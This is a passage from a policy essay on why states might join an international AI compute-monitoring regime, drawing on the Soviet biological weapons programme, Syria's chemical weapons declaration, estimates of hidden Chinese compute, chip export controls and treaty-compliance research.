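A search for undeclared sites changes the calculation much more. Suppose supply records, intelligence and short-notice visits together raise the chance of discovery to 60%. With P at 30, a state would gain by hiding capacity only if that capacity were worth more than 45, so neither state in the example above would hide it. A state that planned to conceal something would want to keep such a search out of the treaty, and would not join if it could not.

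An honest state has less to lose from a search, but inspectors may still raise a false alarm or find secrets unrelated to AI. Britain opposed inspections between the wars because it wanted to hide that its stores were empty. A rule that drives away cheats will therefore also drive away some governments that have other things to hide.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union used the Biological Weapons Convention as cover on a very large scale. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain's proposal for the treaty had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped those provisions from the final text. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, according to an encyclopedia article, *Biological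 Weapons Convention*. It did not require members to list laboratories or admit inspectors.

At about the time Nixon ended the American programme, Soviet leaders decided to create a large new programme of their own, based on recent advances in biotechnology. Zilinskas (2016) sets out to explain this decision in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. In 1973, the year after it signed the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines.

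The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes an organisation with some forty research and production facilities, including a dozen major complexes. About half the staff developed new weapons, and the other half worked on cures and antidotes. The medical work was real, which must have made the organisation a much better cover than one that did no such work. Leitenberg's testimony to the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), gives a total of 40 to 50 facilities for the whole programme, which also drew on the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The two counts evidently differ in what they include, but by either one this was a substantial industry.

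In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it ended. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the article *Soviet biological weapons program*, conclude that officials did not obey the order.

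Two of the conditions for concealment were clearly present. Discovery was unlikely without inspectors, and the other superpower had given up the same weapons. It is harder to see what use the programme had. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken, yet its secrecy made it useless as a deterrent. Perhaps its managers expected to need it in a major war, or perhaps a large secret bureaucracy found reasons to grow.

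It is also uncertain whether the Soviet Union signed in order to hide the programme. Moscow might have been hedging against American cheating, since American intelligence had fed it false hints that the United States was still working on such weapons. But Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists, concluded that this disinformation did not influence the decision to violate the treaty.

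It is also possible that nobody coordinated the two policies, and that diplomats pursued a treaty for the usual diplomatic reasons while scientists and generals pursued a new weapon. Most of what is known comes from people who worked in the civilian half of the programme, and even its managers were not cleared to know how leaders made such decisions. Leaders approved both policies within a few years of each other, so a complete lack of coordination is hard to believe. But a treaty can serve as cover even if no one signed it for that purpose.

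The lack of inspectors is also weak evidence that the Soviet Union joined to conceal a weapons programme. It disliked on-site inspection in nearly every negotiation of the period, including those that led to agreements it mostly kept. The United States, which was not hiding an offensive programme, agreed to remove the verification provisions too.

### A declaration with gaps

Syria hurriedly joined a much stricter treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to declare their chemical weapons and let inspectors verify their destruction. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria acceded to the convention the same day.

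In the middle of a civil war, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 41 facilities at 23 sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visited nearly all of them within weeks. Real disarmament followed, and the last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

Syria's declaration was also incomplete. In 2014 Syria admitted to more facilities, including one for making the poison ricin. Inspectors then found traces of nerve agents at a military research site where Syria had declared none. Syria said it had turned about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones, but inspectors could not confirm what had happened to them. By late 2024 the OPCW team examining the declaration had opened 26 issues and resolved seven.

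Gaps like these do not always mean that a state is hiding weapons, since a government may lack records of weapons it has destroyed, as Iraq's did. But on 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible and concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile. They could compare the sarin with that stockpile because Syria had handed over the part it declared, and the comparison helped to show that it had kept some back.

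Syria may still have gained from concealment. The American strikes that it avoided in 2013 could have threatened the government's survival. The strikes that followed chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018 were brief, and in 2021 Syria lost its vote in the OPCW. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 for largely unrelated reasons. In such a case, the simple formula above makes inspections look more effective than they are, because it assumes that a state gets nothing from its hidden capacity once somebody discovers it, but Syria had already used the weapons by then.

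Syria also had reason to hide weapons even if other treaty members' restraint did not make them more valuable. The government was fighting rebels who had nothing comparable, and it would have wanted the weapons whatever other members did. The treaty mainly benefited the government by removing an immediate threat. Syria is therefore a mixed case, because the government joined to escape a penalty and concealed weapons once it was a member.

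No one yet knows how much it kept. After the change of government, the OPCW began working with the new authorities, and in 2025 it had more than a hundred suspected sites to investigate, in addition to the couple of dozen the old government had declared. Many of the suspected sites may prove irrelevant.

A defector exposed the Soviet programme, and an attack settled the dispute over Syria's compliance. Both kinds of evidence could be slow to appear for AI. A data centre has fewer potential defectors because it employs fewer people than a weapons industry with dozens of sites. A government can also use a secretly trained model for a long time without leaving victims to examine.

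### How much compute could China hide?

Plan A assumes that China will cheat if it can. Its main estimate is that, with a year of preparation, China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. This range is an 80% interval that assumes both sides work competently, so even if they do, there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. Astral Codex Ten uses a round figure of 1.5% for the share that monitors might fail to trace.

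One reader on LessWrong gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, without allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario's story of a Chinese covert project assumes a smaller number, about 500,000 H100e, or a quarter of one per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, a range that includes the scenario's figure.

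The word "unambiguous" matters because Washington might have strong suspicions about a project of this size and still lack the proof it would need to persuade allies or justify destroying anything. If members will act only on proof, a state can leave some clues without provoking a response.

The estimate also depends on American competence and on working verification tools, but Friedman points out that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. If the United States signed before they were working, the interval would not apply to that deal. The estimate is best read as a target for what good monitoring could achieve.

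### What a hidden share buys

Half a million H100e is a lot of computing power by the standards of 2025. At half speed, they would perform 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and could repeat the largest known training run of that year in about 23 days. A covert project of this size could therefore train useful models, and it might satisfy a government that wanted only better code-breaking or military planning.

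In the scenario, the legal industry of 2029 uses about half of its 200 million H100e for AI research, and the hidden project has 1/200 as much research compute. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's conclusion that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

But a project can also gain by using its chips more efficiently. If G is the factor by which it falls short in compute, and its software becomes r times as efficient each year, it makes up the shortfall in

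t = ln G / ln r

years. With G at 200, this takes about 5 years if efficiency triples each year and about 13 years if it grows 1.5-fold. The table applies the same formula to other hidden shares, assuming 200 million H100e in the world and half of them in AI research.

| Hidden share of world compute | H100e | Shortfall | Years at 3-fold a year | Years at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 500 | 5.7 | 15.3 |
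| 0.25% | 500,000 | 200 | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| 0.75% | 1,500,000 | 67 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 1.4% | 2,800,000 | 36 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

This crude illustration shows when the hidden project could do as much effective computing as the whole legal research effort could when the deal began, which is not the same as building superintelligence. It assumes smooth progress and ignores everything except compute and efficiency, but it suggests that the pace of software progress matters more than the number of hidden chips. Hiding fourteen times as many chips saves less than two and a half years at the faster rate, whereas halving the yearly improvement from 3-fold to 1.5-fold adds at least five and a half years.

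The faster rate is close to the historical one. RAND reports that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. But that was the progress of a growing industry with many competing laboratories, and a small secret team would probably do worse on its own, especially if regulators were also slowing research done in the open. The figure of 1.5 has no comparable measurement behind it and is included to show the effect of much slower progress.

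The plan's estimate is more reassuring than the faster column. According to Astral Codex Ten, a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In the crude formula, a project with 1/200 of the compute would take ten years to catch up if its efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. A reader who expects faster progress than that has reason to worry more than the plan's estimate suggests, unless the other factors in its model make up the difference.

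One reader of the scenario did not understand why China's secret project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. The legal companies were about a year away from it when the deal began, yet the covert branch seemed to imply that the secret project would get there only around 2044. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the secret project would have very little.

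Two of the plan's other figures make this answer more plausible. If ten times the compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, a project with one-thirtieth of a leading laboratory's pre-deal compute would need about eleven years to do what the laboratory could have done in one. This estimate leaves out any better methods the project might pick up in that time.

### Borrowed ideas and worn-out chips

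Plan A's weak point is that companies would publish their research, so a covert project could read about every advance in methods without spying on anyone. Forethought observes that software progress is likely to leak to covert projects and hardware progress is not. This is one reason the plan calls for AI to improve mostly through more chips, which would leave fewer new algorithms for a secret project to copy.

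Forethought's alternative of pausing chips and letting software improve would therefore help a covert project more. Forethought suggests reducing this problem through tighter information security, methods that work only at large scale, and software that runs badly on the hardware a covert project is likely to have. A commenter on Plan A's announcement thinks that about 90% of algorithmic progress already depends on scale. If so, a covert project might be unable to use most published advances, even though it could read them.

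Hidden hardware also wears out. Another commenter notes that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use, and a covert project might struggle to replace them under a regime that tracks new ones. If a fifth of the surviving chips fail each year, about a third are left after five years. The project with 1/200 of the compute then needs about 6 years to catch up at the 3-fold rate instead of 5, and 29 years at the 1.5-fold rate instead of 13. If software progress is slow, chip failures could therefore hinder a covert project more than inspections would.

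Other critics expect a sudden leap in algorithmic efficiency instead of steady improvement. One thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that AI could become superhuman on modest hardware, which limits on large data centres would do little to stop. Another assumes that running a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and one H100 is roughly fast enough for that. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100s could then run the equivalent of more than a million brains, given an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do.

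Even a much smaller discovery would upset the estimates. An algorithm 30 times as efficient would reduce the 200-fold shortfall to less than 7, which the project could make up in under five years even at the slow rate. Everyone else would have the new algorithm too, but members that kept the rules would not be allowed to use it.

A LessWrong user replies that such leaps are rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which is evidence that they are difficult, and the user asks why much more effort would go into such discoveries under Plan A. An obvious candidate is the plan's research workforce, which would grow from millions to billions of AI systems as capable as top human experts, with a growing stock of chips to run them. Regulators would steer these systems away from dangerous discoveries, perhaps successfully. But past failures by a few thousand human researchers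 are weak evidence about what a workforce of that size would find, even by accident.

### Would it be worth the risk?

The modelling behind Plan A estimates a chance of about 10% that a covert project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and about 50% that the deal would collapse or badly degrade by then. By these estimates, hidden chips are a smaller danger than an open breakdown, in which the legal stock of compute would be far larger than anything a state had concealed.

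A 10% chance of success could also discourage concealment, because if every failure led to exposure, success would have to be worth more than nine times the penalty. But a project can fail without being detected, which lowers that threshold, and some governments might think superintelligence is worth almost any penalty. A state might also hide chips as insurance against its rival's cheating, and could then consider them worthwhile without winning a race.

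The AI Futures Project expects the danger to fade. In its scenario, both countries are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and can audit AI systems without exposing private information. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world that pauses AI at the level of top human experts. It thinks members would very probably detect an effort of this size even without these tools, though it is less sure.

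The deal's designers consider covert projects much more worrying if governments wait until an intelligence explosion is well under way. They are fairly comfortable with a deal that begins a year before AI can fully automate coding, and would prefer one that begins sooner. A late deal lets a secret project start with better software and gives a state more time to prepare. A government that meant to hide something would therefore have good reason to keep negotiating for another year or two before signing.

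## Joining for rewards, to escape penalties or to watch a rival

A government can join a compute monitoring regime without caring much about the limits. Other members may offer it chips or access to AI models, or promise to stop punishing it, or it may just want to see inside its rival's data centres. It could join for any of these reasons, whatever it plans to do with its own compute. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to escape air strikes and kept some of its weapons, and North Korea accepted fuel oil while it worked on uranium.

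### What the nuclear bargain paid for

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its non-nuclear-weapon members from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it also promises them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Much of this help comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose Technical Cooperation programme gives IAEA members training, equipment and advice on subjects ranging from cancer treatment to power stations.

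Some of this help may have encouraged states to seek nuclear weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the agency's own programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier research had ignored in favour of help from other countries. They compared records of its projects with states' decisions to pursue nuclear weapons since 1972. Help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel, was associated with a significantly higher chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons.

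Only about ten states began to pursue nuclear weapons in those years, so the result depends on few cases. A government that already wanted a bomb also had good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, so the ambition may have led to the help rather than the other way round. Either way, the treaty's benefits reached states it was meant to restrain, which is a concern for anyone designing a reward.

Hymans (2011) argues nearly the opposite, that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's weapons capacity, because foreign partners can draw its scientists into civilian work or out of the country. Hymans's case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which had nuclear ambitions but never built a bomb. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, suggests that power programmes rarely led to weapons partly because governments expected them to and intervened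 to prevent it.

The difference between power stations and fuel-cycle projects makes these findings easier to reconcile. A country that buys reactors and fuel from abroad has a lot to lose if its suppliers cut it off, while one that can make its own fuel has less to lose and is closer to being able to build a bomb.

### Paying members in compute

As rewards, AI chips are more like help with the nuclear fuel cycle than like radiotherapy machines, because the same chips can serve a hospital or train a forbidden model. Access to a model that runs on someone else's computers is a safer reward, because the supplier can watch how the recipient uses it, offer an older version, and cut off access if the recipient breaks the rules.

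The most developed proposal nevertheless uses access to chips as the reward. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency that, like the IAEA, would both check compliance and spread the benefits. Members of a supporting "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could start buying again.

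Only a few exporters would have to agree. Belfield notes that each controlled item of nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The most advanced AI chips also make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the agreement would not affect ordinary electronics.

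Another advantage of using chips as a reward is that they go out of date. A state that needs new chips every year or two has to stay on good terms with its suppliers, whereas it could take a single large payment and then cheat. Chips work less well as a reward under a regime that halts large training runs, because they would add to the capacity that inspectors were trying to contain. Such a regime would do better to offer money or hosted AI services.

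The problem with all these rewards is that they require trust, from the recipient if the supplier can withdraw the benefit and from the supplier if it cannot. The leader's promises may become less believable as its AI improves, since a country with overwhelming superiority could stop sharing without consequences. A follower might therefore ask for a say in which systems the leader builds, in addition to benefits, and granting this would reduce the leader's power.

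Washington's record won't help persuade other governments that a reward for joining will last. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule was meant to give the best American models and large clusters of chips to destinations willing to accept certain safety and security measures. Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May, but that month the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Any government that began preparing to earn the reward in January 2025 lost the offer within four months.

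### Export controls as leverage

The United States already trades chips for information on a small scale. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a rule that took effect in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment and the buyer to screen its customers. Applicants must also list any remote users from China and several other countries. A Chinese company that wants the chips therefore has to accept some outside scrutiny, though this falls far short of admitting inspectors.

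In November the United States tightened its controls with a rule that BIS (2026) said was meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

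The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at half speed, they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about a month, but would need more than forty years to match the largest known run of 2025. The rule covers clusters far smaller than those used to train the best models. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres linked into a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several connected buildings.

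Controls like these make staying outside a regime more expensive, but they also make it more attractive for China to build its own chips. Suppose the controls cost a state 5 units a year. It could join a regime, which costs 3 a year in lost secrecy and freedom of action, and have the controls lifted. Or it could build its own chip industry, which costs 20 and takes ten years, during which the controls still hurt. Over twenty years, ignoring the fact that later costs matter less, the totals are:

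| What the state does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Puts up with the controls | 100 |
| Builds its own industry | 70 |
| Joins, certain that the controls will end | 60 |
| Joins, with a one-in-five chance that they stay anyway | 80 |

Joining is better for the state than building only if it trusts the promise to lift the controls, which here means seeing no more than a 10% chance that they will stay.

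Harsher controls can make joining the better choice. If they cost 8 a year, building costs 100 and joining costs 92, even with the same one-in-five doubt. But harsher controls may also make a government build faster. If it can finish in six years instead of ten, building costs 68 and is again the better choice. A state could also join and use the chips that membership brings while it builds factories to make its own, much as a state that joined to buy time would.

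China does not yet face this choice, because the United States has not offered to lift the controls in return for Chinese declarations. American officials who value the controls for keeping the United States ahead would not want to give them up, and the controls cannot persuade China to join if they will stay in place regardless. Belfield expected an agency of American allies to be more likely than one that included China, though a route to buying chips would at least offer China more than a flat ban does.

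Belfield also acknowledges that restricting chips encourages smuggling, domestic supply chains, and research into methods that need less compute. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small, but Epoch AI's later estimate of the chips smuggled into China makes that judgment look dated.

### China's own controls

Beijing is building similar leverage. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list that would prohibit or restrict the export of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents serving defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It also mentions methods for designing stacked AI chips. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine,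 and Solar Techs* (2026) presents the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. With this kind of access, the model stays on the supplier's computers. That makes hosted access a good reward, because China could cut it off.

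If the list takes effect, China could offer licences to countries that joined a regime it favoured and withhold them from others. A government that relied on Chinese models might join. It might instead switch to American models or train its own, especially if it suspected that the licences would come with further conditions. The list could also make it harder for China itself to join a regime. A regime that required Chinese companies to show foreigners how a restricted model works might need an exception to Chinese law, which the officials who drew up the list might oppose.

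### The threat of sabotage

A state might also accept monitoring so that a rival does not attack its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading AI powers can already sabotage each other. If one state seems about to achieve dominance through AI, or to lose control of its AI, others have reason to stop it. They could start by covertly spoiling its training runs and go as far as bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike Plan A's mutual destruction of chips, it does not depend on a treaty.

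Under MAIM, a state that isn't seeking dominance wants its rivals to know that. The measures Hendrycks and colleagues list for keeping the arrangement stable include transparency into data centres, building them far from cities, and giving clear warnings about what would provoke an attack. Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes also supports transparency, since a rival's suspicion grows with every year without news and one reliable report can remove it. A state could therefore protect itself better by opening its data centres than by guarding them.

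But inspectors would also learn where the data centres are and how their power and cooling work, which would help a saboteur. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it declares will prefer to bury its chips, scatter them and buy fewer components from abroad. Iran's experience is discouraging. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of its centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to install thousands more.

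The threat of attack encourages states to join only if complying keeps them safe. A state that opened its data centres and was attacked anyway would have been better off hiding them, and every other government would notice. The state making the threat must also commit not to attack those that comply, and it may not want to give up an option it thinks is working.

### Seeing inside the rival's programme

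Former American officials have defended talks with China mainly for what the United States could learn from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export control matters at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. In July 2026, Chu said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chu added that a country that cuts itself off cannot understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

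Chu was defending dialogue, which had not yet produced even a detailed agenda. The argument is stronger for monitoring, because inspectors can count chips, while diplomats mostly rely on what the other side chooses to tell them. The high end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the low end, so Washington could learn a lot from monitoring.

A state can benefit from joining a regime that limits nothing, because monitoring gives it information about its rivals. Suppose a government sees a 50% chance that a rival is about to pull far ahead, which would bring it a loss of 100 if it were unprepared. A crash programme costing 40 would prevent the loss. Without more information, the government should start the programme, since 40 is less than the expected loss of 50. If monitoring reliably showed whether the rival was about to pull ahead, the government would need the programme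 only half the time, at an average cost of 20. It should therefore accept costs of up to 20 to join, even if it cares nothing about mutual restraint.

The rival need not lose from this. If it was never close, it may gain, because it no longer faces a competitor's crash programme. Something like this happened in the early 1960s, when American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than many Americans had feared. Information about vulnerabilities is different, since one side can use it against the other. Chu's remarks covered both kinds of information, and a Chinese official reading them would probably remember what he said about vulnerabilities.

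China can make the same argument for joining, since it would learn how American laboratories organise their work. That knowledge may be worth more to China, as the follower, than a count of Chinese chips is to the United States. Each government has to weigh what it would learn against the risk of exposing its own secrets. The wish to watch a rival may also last longer than it did in older arms control. Missile silos stay in place for decades, but a count of a rival's chips is out of date within a year, so a state that joined to watch has reason to stay.

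### States caught between the two leaders

Most countries are not trying to win an AI race, so they would judge a regime largely by its effect on their trade. Malaysia has more at stake than most. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country has 117 data centres, and that data centres and cloud computing accounted for about RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Across all industries, about RM60 billion came from the United States and RM38 billion from China. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the whole region as benefiting from spending by both countries' technology companies.

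The November rule made it harder to serve both. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess, but a property consultant in Johor also says that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding.

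Malaysia complied at once. Its trade minister said on 18 November that data centres should follow the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six related firms on 24 November, the Malaysian government had data centres told not to host or serve them. Singapore had responded to the new chip rule on 16 November by defending its reputation. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with the country to circumvent other countries' laws.

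These governments are already enforcing rules they had no part in writing. An international regime could offer them something better, such as a certificate that their data centres are compliant, which both American suppliers and Chinese customers would have to accept. It would also give them some protection against the next change in US policy. In exchange, they would have to admit inspectors and might lose customers who valued discretion. If the great powers began sabotaging each other's computing facilities, a host country could also have the target on its own soil.

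A host could instead stay out and sell computing power to anyone who wanted to avoid the rules. Belfield compares such a "compute haven" to a tax haven. Customers would pay a haven more under a stricter regime, so a halt would make havens much more profitable than a warning regime would. But a haven needs a steady supply of chips, and Belfield expects the exporting countries to cut it off. That is convincing as long as they control the supply. If China had chips to spare, it could keep a haven running. Belfield also warns that large importers without strong AI regulation of their own, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent having to earn access.

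The countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment need rewards less, since everyone else depends on their products. They have already given up sales to support American policy. Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* notes that American rules have effectively stopped ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan from selling advanced machines to Chinese customers. China has since written its own rules, which can apply to foreign-made goods containing Chinese items, so these companies could face demands from both governments.

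What the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would want in return for joining depends on the terms of the regime. Plan A would let the world's stock of compute keep growing fast, which would be excellent business for ASML, especially if China could buy its machines again. A halt to large training runs would remove much of the reason to buy those machines. But a halt would depend even more on these countries' participation, because a chip register has to begin at their factories. They could therefore demand the most in return for joining a halt, under which they would also lose the most business.

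## What a state's decision to join, and the terms it seeks, reveal about its motive

A state's motive for joining a compute monitoring regime is a separate question from whether it obeys the rules. A state that wants to freeze a lead can obey every rule for as long as the regime lasts, because the rules keep it ahead. A state that is buying time obeys until it leaves. A state that hides chips breaks the rules when it submits a declaration that omits them. Even a state that joined sincerely, to restrain a rival, may cheat later if the temptation grows.

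The other members need to know both why a state joined and whether it is complying. Even if they were certain it was complying, they would still want to know whether it planned to leave in three years. They cannot observe its motives directly, but before inspections begin they can see whether it joins and which terms it asks for.

### When joining tells observers something

A state's decision to join reveals something about its motive only if some kinds of state would find joining too burdensome. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, describes two hypothetical members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). One joined gladly because it never wanted nuclear weapons, while the other wanted them but joined because of pressure from allies, the offer of civil nuclear technology and the fear of becoming a pariah. The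 membership list doesn't distinguish between them, and the reluctant member has good reason to pose as a willing one.

Burdens can separate such states through signalling or screening. In signalling, a state chooses a burdensome step that a less committed state would not copy, such as opening its data centres to foreigners before any treaty requires it. In screening, the other members set terms that only some kinds of state will accept.

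Suppose surprise inspections would do 4 units of harm to an honest state, through lost secrets and inconvenience, and 15 to a state with hidden chips. The regime offers a basic membership without surprise inspections and a full membership with them, which also brings extra chips worth 8 units. The honest state chooses full membership, for a net gain of 4. The concealing state chooses basic membership, because the extra chips would not make up for the risk. If the extra chips were worth more than 15, both states would choose full membership, and the choice would no longer distinguish them. It would also fail to distinguish them if the honest state had so many secrets that inspections would do it more than 8 units of harm, because neither state would then choose full membership.

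The burdens of a treaty can fall on a state before it joins, such as dismantling a forbidden programme or winning over a hostile parliament, or only if it later breaks its word. Political scientists disagree about which kind does more to explain why treaty members comply.

### Do treaties change behaviour or attract the well-behaved?

States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, and some scholars concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states mostly choose treaties they would find easy to keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. A school board member who didn't know about the switch might conclude that rehearsals are useless.

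Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this standard, the SALT I limits on missiles look shallow. They froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II would have let the two arsenals grow by 50–70%.

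Deeper treaties should need more enforcement, because they make cheating more rewarding. In a simple model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, Downs and colleagues find that threatening to restore high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even threatening to restore them forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The naval treaty of 1922 required more of its members than most arms agreements, and they also cheated on it more. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced.

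The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are difficult cases for this argument because they made deep cuts without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts may have been less deep than they look, since the Soviet system that would have kept building the weapons no longer existed. That answer is reasonable for the agreements of the early 1990s but weaker for the INF Treaty of 1987, which Moscow signed while that system was still in place.

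If a compute monitoring regime required states only to announce training runs that their companies would have advertised anyway, compliance would be excellent but would reveal almost nothing about motive. A halt to large runs would be much harder to comply with, so compliance would reveal more.

#### The evidence from currency rules

The most thorough attempt to separate the two effects concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments abroad for things like imports and interest. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF does not reward it directly or punish countries that hold back. In records for up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997, countries restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations where they had accepted Article VIII and in 76% of those where they had not.

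*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) compared countries in similar economic circumstances to estimate how much of that gap the promise itself caused. In one typical situation, a country had an 87% chance of imposing restrictions if it had not accepted Article VIII and a 69% chance if it had. The effect was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, and it had practically vanished by the sixth year. Simmons attributes the effect to governments' concern for their reputation with traders and investors, who will take their business elsewhere if a government breaks a legal promise.

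Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and found that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. Over about four years before acceptance, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF encourages this by urging members to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII. Comparing signatories with other countries therefore does not isolate the effect of signing, because the countries that chose to sign may already have differed from those that did not.

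Some reasons for signing, such as a government's real commitment to open markets, cannot be measured directly. When von Stein used a statistical model designed to account for them, the estimated effect of the promise fell to 13 points in the first year after restrictions ended and to almost nothing from the second. By this estimate, selection accounts for between 31% and 95% of the effect found by the standard method. On this view, Article VIII mainly screens out governments that do not intend to comply, because joining takes enough effort to deter them.

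Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, governments that expect to break it will avoid making it, so a treaty that constrains its members should also screen them. Governments may also have removed restrictions early because they intended to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before they signed. They also argued that von Stein's model relied on fragile assumptions, and that much of the disagreement came from how each study accounted for the passage of time.

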